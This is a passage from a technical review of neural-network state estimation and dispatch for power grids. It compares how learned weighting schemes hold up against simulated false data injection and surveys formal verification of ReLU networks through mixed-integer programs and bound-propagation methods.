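| Looser | 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0064 | 0.0152 |
| Looser | Average | 0.0040 | 0.0064 | 0.0117 |
| Stricter | 1 | 0.0105 | 0.0177 | 0.0161 |
| Stricter | 2 | 0.0060 | 0.0194 | 0.0113 |
| Stricter | 3 | 0.0038 | 0.0158 | 0.0518 |
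| Stricter | Average | 0.0068 | 0.0176 | 0.0264 |

Learned weights gave the lowest error in every row. Over all six sets, they cut the error by 55% compared with fixed weights and by 72% compared with frozen ones. The advantage was smaller in the worst 1% of snapshots, where the voltage error was 52% lower than with fixed weights and the angle error 43% lower. The network also did much better than an earlier one by the same group, which was designed for the 14-bus grid and retrained for this one. The earlier network's average errors were 0.0140 under the looser rules and 0.0451 under the stricter ones.

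All of these networks have physics in their training, so the 55% gain comes from better weights, not from physics. The paper does not report how much the results vary across repeated training runs. The frozen network's error in one area is 0.0518, more than three times its error in any other set, which suggests that chance in training can affect the results a lot.

### Why stricter hiding went with larger errors

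The best network's error rose by 71% under the stricter rules, which seems odd. The attacker has the same aim in both cases, so an extra restriction can only reduce how far the false state can get from the true one.

One explanation is that the simulated attacker maximises the distance between the false state and the true one, rather than the network's error. The network's only inputs are the injections, and the false state furthest from the true one need not have the injections that cause the largest error. A restriction that reduces the distance can therefore still increase the network's error.

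The rules may also differ in how far they let each injection change. Falas and colleagues list a 75% cap on that change for the looser rules but not for the stricter ones. If the stricter rules had no such cap, the inputs they allowed could have been much further from anything in the training data. The solver may also have missed the furthest possible false state, since problems like this can have many local optima.

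Most of the increase came from area 1, where the error nearly quadrupled. The error rose by about half in area 3 and fell slightly in area 2. Knowing how far the false states were from the true ones in each area would help to separate these explanations, but the paper gives only the network's errors. The results don't show that hiding a manipulation carefully makes it more harmful in general.

### The voltage limit in this test

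The range of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit applies to the false state that the attacker wants to suggest. It resembles the range limits that control rooms place on readings, but the network receives no voltage readings, so no software in the test checks one against a limit. The researchers never varied the range, so the test cannot show whether a narrower one would have reduced the error or a wider one increased it.

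The range may not have mattered much for the reported errors. Learned weights cut the voltage error by 68%, the angle error by 54% and the equally weighted average of the two by 55%. The reduction in the average is so close to the reduction in the angle error that angles must make up roughly nine tenths of the error or more. For the network with learned weights, this implies an average angle error of a little over half a degree. The test allowed angles in the false state between −180 and 180 degrees, so only the other rules restricted them.

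An error of half a degree can matter to an operator, because if the angle difference across a line with a reactance of 0.1 per unit is wrong by that much, the estimated flow is wrong by nearly 9 megawatts. The reported errors are also averages over all 118 buses, although the attacker altered at most 16. If most of the error is in the altered area, the estimates there could be several times worse than the average.

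The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a classical estimator for comparison. Weighted least squares would accept a consistent false state almost unchanged, so its error would be close to the distance between the false state and the true one. An error of 0.0068 would mean that the network had removed most of the manipulation if that distance averaged 0.05, but almost none of it if the distance averaged 0.007.

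## Proving how a network behaves over its whole operating range

Parker's search found inputs on which a learned power flow model was badly wrong, and random tests would probably have missed them. A search that finds no such inputs is weak evidence that a model is accurate, because it may have missed the inputs where the model fails. Formal verification replaces the search with a proof that covers every input in a stated region. If the control software rejects every reading outside that region, the proof covers every input the network receives, including false readings.

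### From a box to a bound

The first step is to state the region of inputs the proof covers, usually a box with a lower and an upper bound for each input. Range limits enforce a region of this shape.

The second step is to describe the network to a solver. Most networks in this research consist of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number ẑ, and outputs z = max(0, ẑ). If ẑ always lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u* within the box, four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

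z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u r, z ≤ ẑ − l (1 − r)

The variable r can only be 0 or 1. If r is 0, the first and third inequalities force z to be 0. If r is 1, the second and fourth force z to equal ẑ. Together with the weighted sums, these inequalities form a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The third step is to find the network's worst output over all inputs in the box. *E-Globe* (2026), a paper on verification methods, frames this as checking whether the network's smallest output is non-negative. An input in the box that makes the output negative is a counterexample.

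The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Each ReLU unit can double the number of combinations of r, and a network with 150 units has about 10⁴⁵. Solvers rule out most of them in large groups, but the solving time can still grow exponentially with the number of units.

Faster methods such as CROWN enclose each unit's response between two straight lines and calculate guaranteed bounds on the output. If the bounds are too wide to settle the question, the result is "unknown", and the software can split the problem into smaller cases and try again. Such tools are now general-purpose, and eight teams entered the 2025 contest described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

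### A network with one hidden unit

Suppose three buses lie at equal distances along a feeder and only the first two have voltage meters, which read *a* and *b*. A simple estimate for the third bus continues the straight line through the first two, which gives 2b − a. A tiny network can do this with one ReLU unit:

ẑ = 2b − a − 0.5, z = max(0, ẑ), estimate = z + 0.5

Interval arithmetic finds the range of ẑ by combining the extremes of the inputs. If both readings must lie between 0.8 and 1.2 per unit, the largest ẑ is 2.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1 and the smallest is 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.1. The unit sets negative values to zero, so the estimate lies between 0.5 and 1.6.

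| Limits on both readings | Range of ẑ | Range of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80–1.20 | −0.10 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 1.60 |
| 0.90–1.10 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.70 to 1.30 |
| 0.95–1.05 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.85 to 1.15 |

The narrower boxes also make the problem easier to solve. In the last two rows ẑ is always positive, so the solver can fix r at 1.

These bounds are exact because each reading enters the calculation only once. In a larger network, a reading reaches the output by several routes, and interval arithmetic lets it take a different value on each. If an output is the difference between two identical units that each range from 0 to 1.1, it is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1.1 to 1.1. This overestimate accumulates from layer to layer.

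The estimate reaches 1.6 only when neighbouring buses read 0.8 and 1.2, which is hardly plausible. If their readings may differ by at most 0.05, the estimate stays between 0.75 and 1.25 even with the widest limits. A mixed-integer solver can use this rule, but plain interval arithmetic can't. The software must also apply the rule to incoming readings, because the proof assumes that they satisfy it.

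### Networks that classify grid states

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) applied the mixed-integer method to networks that label grid states as safe or unsafe. A state was safe if it met the N-1 rule for a chosen set of lines and, for the 14-bus grid, if small disturbances also died out. The inputs were mainly generator outputs, scaled from 0 to 1 across each generator's permitted range.

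| Grid | Inputs | Hidden units | Accuracy on test states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses, DC model | 4 | 150 | 97.8% |
| 14 buses, AC model | 4 | 150 | 99.8% |
| 162 buses, DC model | 17 | 400 | 99.7% |
| 162 buses, AC model, uncertain loads and wind | 29 | 300 | 90.5% |

The 99.8% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because only 1% of the test states were safe and labelling every state unsafe would have scored 99.0%.

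On the 162-bus grid with the DC model, the solver proved that the network labels a state unsafe whenever every input is below 59.4% of its range, which leaves too little generation. The true boundary was 66.2%. Adding the constraint that generation must match consumption raised the proven bound to 65.2%, because the solver no longer had to consider impossible states. This proof took 22 seconds for a network with 80% of its weights removed, but the solver had produced no answer for the full network after 50 minutes.

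Proving that a network gives the same label throughout a region does not prove that the label is correct. On the 9-bus grid, the region that the smaller network provably labelled safe extended slightly beyond the truly safe one, so the network was guaranteed to label some unsafe states safe. Only a comparison with a conventional calculation revealed this.

The solver also looked for small input changes that produce a wrong label. For the 162-bus network with the AC model, changing each input by at most 0.1% of its range could produce a wrong label for 4.2% of the test states, in addition to the 9.5% that the network already got wrong. With changes of 1%, the share rose from 4.2% to 31.6%. On the 9-bus grid, adding 1,152 such counterexamples to the training data raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%.

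### Worst-case errors in dispatch

Networks that choose generator outputs are well suited to proofs because the limits they must respect are known. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict the cheapest generation for a given set of loads, using the DC model. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They compared the largest violation of a generator's limits among 100,000 sampled load patterns with the proven worst case over the full range of loads. The table gives these violations in megawatts.

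| Grid | Average over test samples | Worst of 100,000 samples | Proven worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 118 buses | 8.2 | 149 | 998 |
| 300 buses | 15.3 | 475 | 3,659 |

Across seven grids, the proven worst violations of generator and line limits averaged 6.7 times the worst found by sampling. For line overloads on the 118-bus grid, the ratio was 32.7. But on the 57-bus grid, the solver proved that no load pattern in the range considered would overload a line.

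The worst inputs lay at the edges of the box. On three of the grids, when the same networks were verified only for loads between 68% and 92%, every worst case was less than a fifth of its original size. Venzke and colleagues therefore recommend training a network on a wider box than the one in which it will operate. A range check can then keep its inputs inside the smaller box.

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) objects that using verification to decide whether to adopt a network requires a lot of computation and leads to overly pessimistic conclusions. This criticism is fair for ordinary operation, since hundreds of loads are rarely at opposite extremes by chance. It is weaker when someone may be choosing the inputs, although other checks on the loads would still restrict that choice.

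If the reported loads are false, a guarantee that a generator's setting stays within its rating still holds, because it concerns only the network's output and a fixed limit. The exception is the generator that balances the grid, whose output depends on actual consumption. A guarantee about line flows no longer holds, because the proof calculates the flows from the reported loads, while the real flows depend on the real loads. A line can therefore be overloaded even though the proof is correct.

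### Proofs for a learned state estimator

Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues (2023), in *Analytical Verification of Deep Neural Network Performance*, examined networks that estimate the voltages on distribution feeders from a few phasor measurement units. The first feeder had 34 nodes, three measurement units and a network with 60 hidden neurons. The analysis covered a very small box of inputs, in which each reading could differ from its true value by up to the instrument's tolerance, 0.05% in magnitude and 0.025 degrees in angle.

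At every node, the proven largest error in voltage magnitude exceeded the largest error in ordinary tests. For the estimate at any node to be wrong by 1%, the readings had to be off by at least 0.82%, about 16 times the tolerance. For 10 of the 30 nodes, no permitted change in the readings could cause an error that large.

The analysis was repeated on a real feeder with more than 600 nodes on each phase and a single measurement unit at its head. An error of 0.2% in any estimate required readings that were off by at least 5.4%. For 527 of 642 nodes, the solver found no change to the readings that would cause an error that large.

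That stability may have the usual drawback of relying on familiar states. If the estimates are also stable when the voltage reading changes, a real 5% rise at the head of the feeder would raise voltages all along it but hardly change the estimates.

The guarantee covers meter noise but not manipulation, because a range check cannot keep readings within a fixed distance of their true values when those values are unknown.

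Verifying the estimator over the full validity range would solve the enforcement problem. The solver could prove that the estimates stay within certain bounds, but it could not bound their error, because a few readings on a large feeder do not determine the true state. This guarantee is weaker than the one possible for a dispatch network, whose inputs determine the correct answer.

### Larger networks and grids

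Proofs become harder with the AC equations, which multiply voltages and currents. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) bounded the violations of all operating limits on grids of 57 to 793 buses, which they describe as a first for large AC dispatch networks. The largest network had 750 hidden units and predicted the voltage at every bus, from which the software calculated flows and generation.

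For a neural network trained in the ordinary way on a 793-bus grid, the guarantee was that no voltage would exceed its limits by more than 53 per unit. That is over 21,000 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt grid, so the guarantee is useless, although the worst violation in 5,000 tests was only 0.01 per unit. Giraud and colleagues then added the CROWN bounds to the training loss to reduce the guaranteed worst case. This lowered the bound to 0.35 per unit, but training took about 42% longer. The worst violation in tests of the new neural network was 0.05 per unit, which is half the width of a normal operating range, so its true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35.

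Narrowing the box removed nearly all of the violations for the networks that Giraud and colleagues trained to predict generator settings directly. For the networks that predict voltages, large bounds remained even in very small boxes, because straight-line bounds on products of voltages and currents are loose. Lines with very low reactance also magnify errors. On a line with a reactance of 0.0002 per unit, a voltage error of 0.01 per unit becomes a current error of about 50 per unit.

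Exact answers remain limited to much smaller cases. *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks* calculates how far a neural network's dispatch can be from one that the grid could carry out. The solver found the exact worst case for grids of 3 and 14 buses. At 37 buses, the gap between the worst case it found and its upper bound was 55% at best.

Much larger networks are manageable if the aim is only to find bad cases. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studied networks with up to 9.6 million parameters that decide which power lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. The method searched for the conditions in which these decisions would cut off the most customers, even after operators had adjusted generation as well as possible. It always found worse cases than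 random sampling did. The result is a guaranteed lower bound on the true worst case, which could be worse, so an operator could use it to reject a network but not to approve one.

*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) derives bounds for a network that has to cover many possible line outages. The margin for each first-layer unit is proportional to the size of the input region, so here too a wider region gives looser bounds.

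### Conditions outside the box

Venzke and colleagues left out loads above 100% because the dispatch problem then often had no solution without disconnecting customers, which they considered abnormal. That is reasonable for training, but a neural network verified only up to 100% load has no guarantee during a shortage. Similarly, one verified for voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit would have lost its guarantee in the last minute before the Iberian blackout.

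A range check can at least detect inputs outside the box and hand over to a conventional method, although that method may fail to converge for those inputs. Extending the box to cover emergencies loosens the bounds and requires training data for conditions that operators have rarely seen.

A change in the grid's layout can invalidate a proof even if every reading stays within its allowed range. Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed set of lines. When a line trips, the flows redistribute and the proven limits on them no longer apply, even if every load is still between 60% and 100%. The software therefore has to check the breaker states as well as the ranges, and an intruder may be able to falsify the breaker states too.
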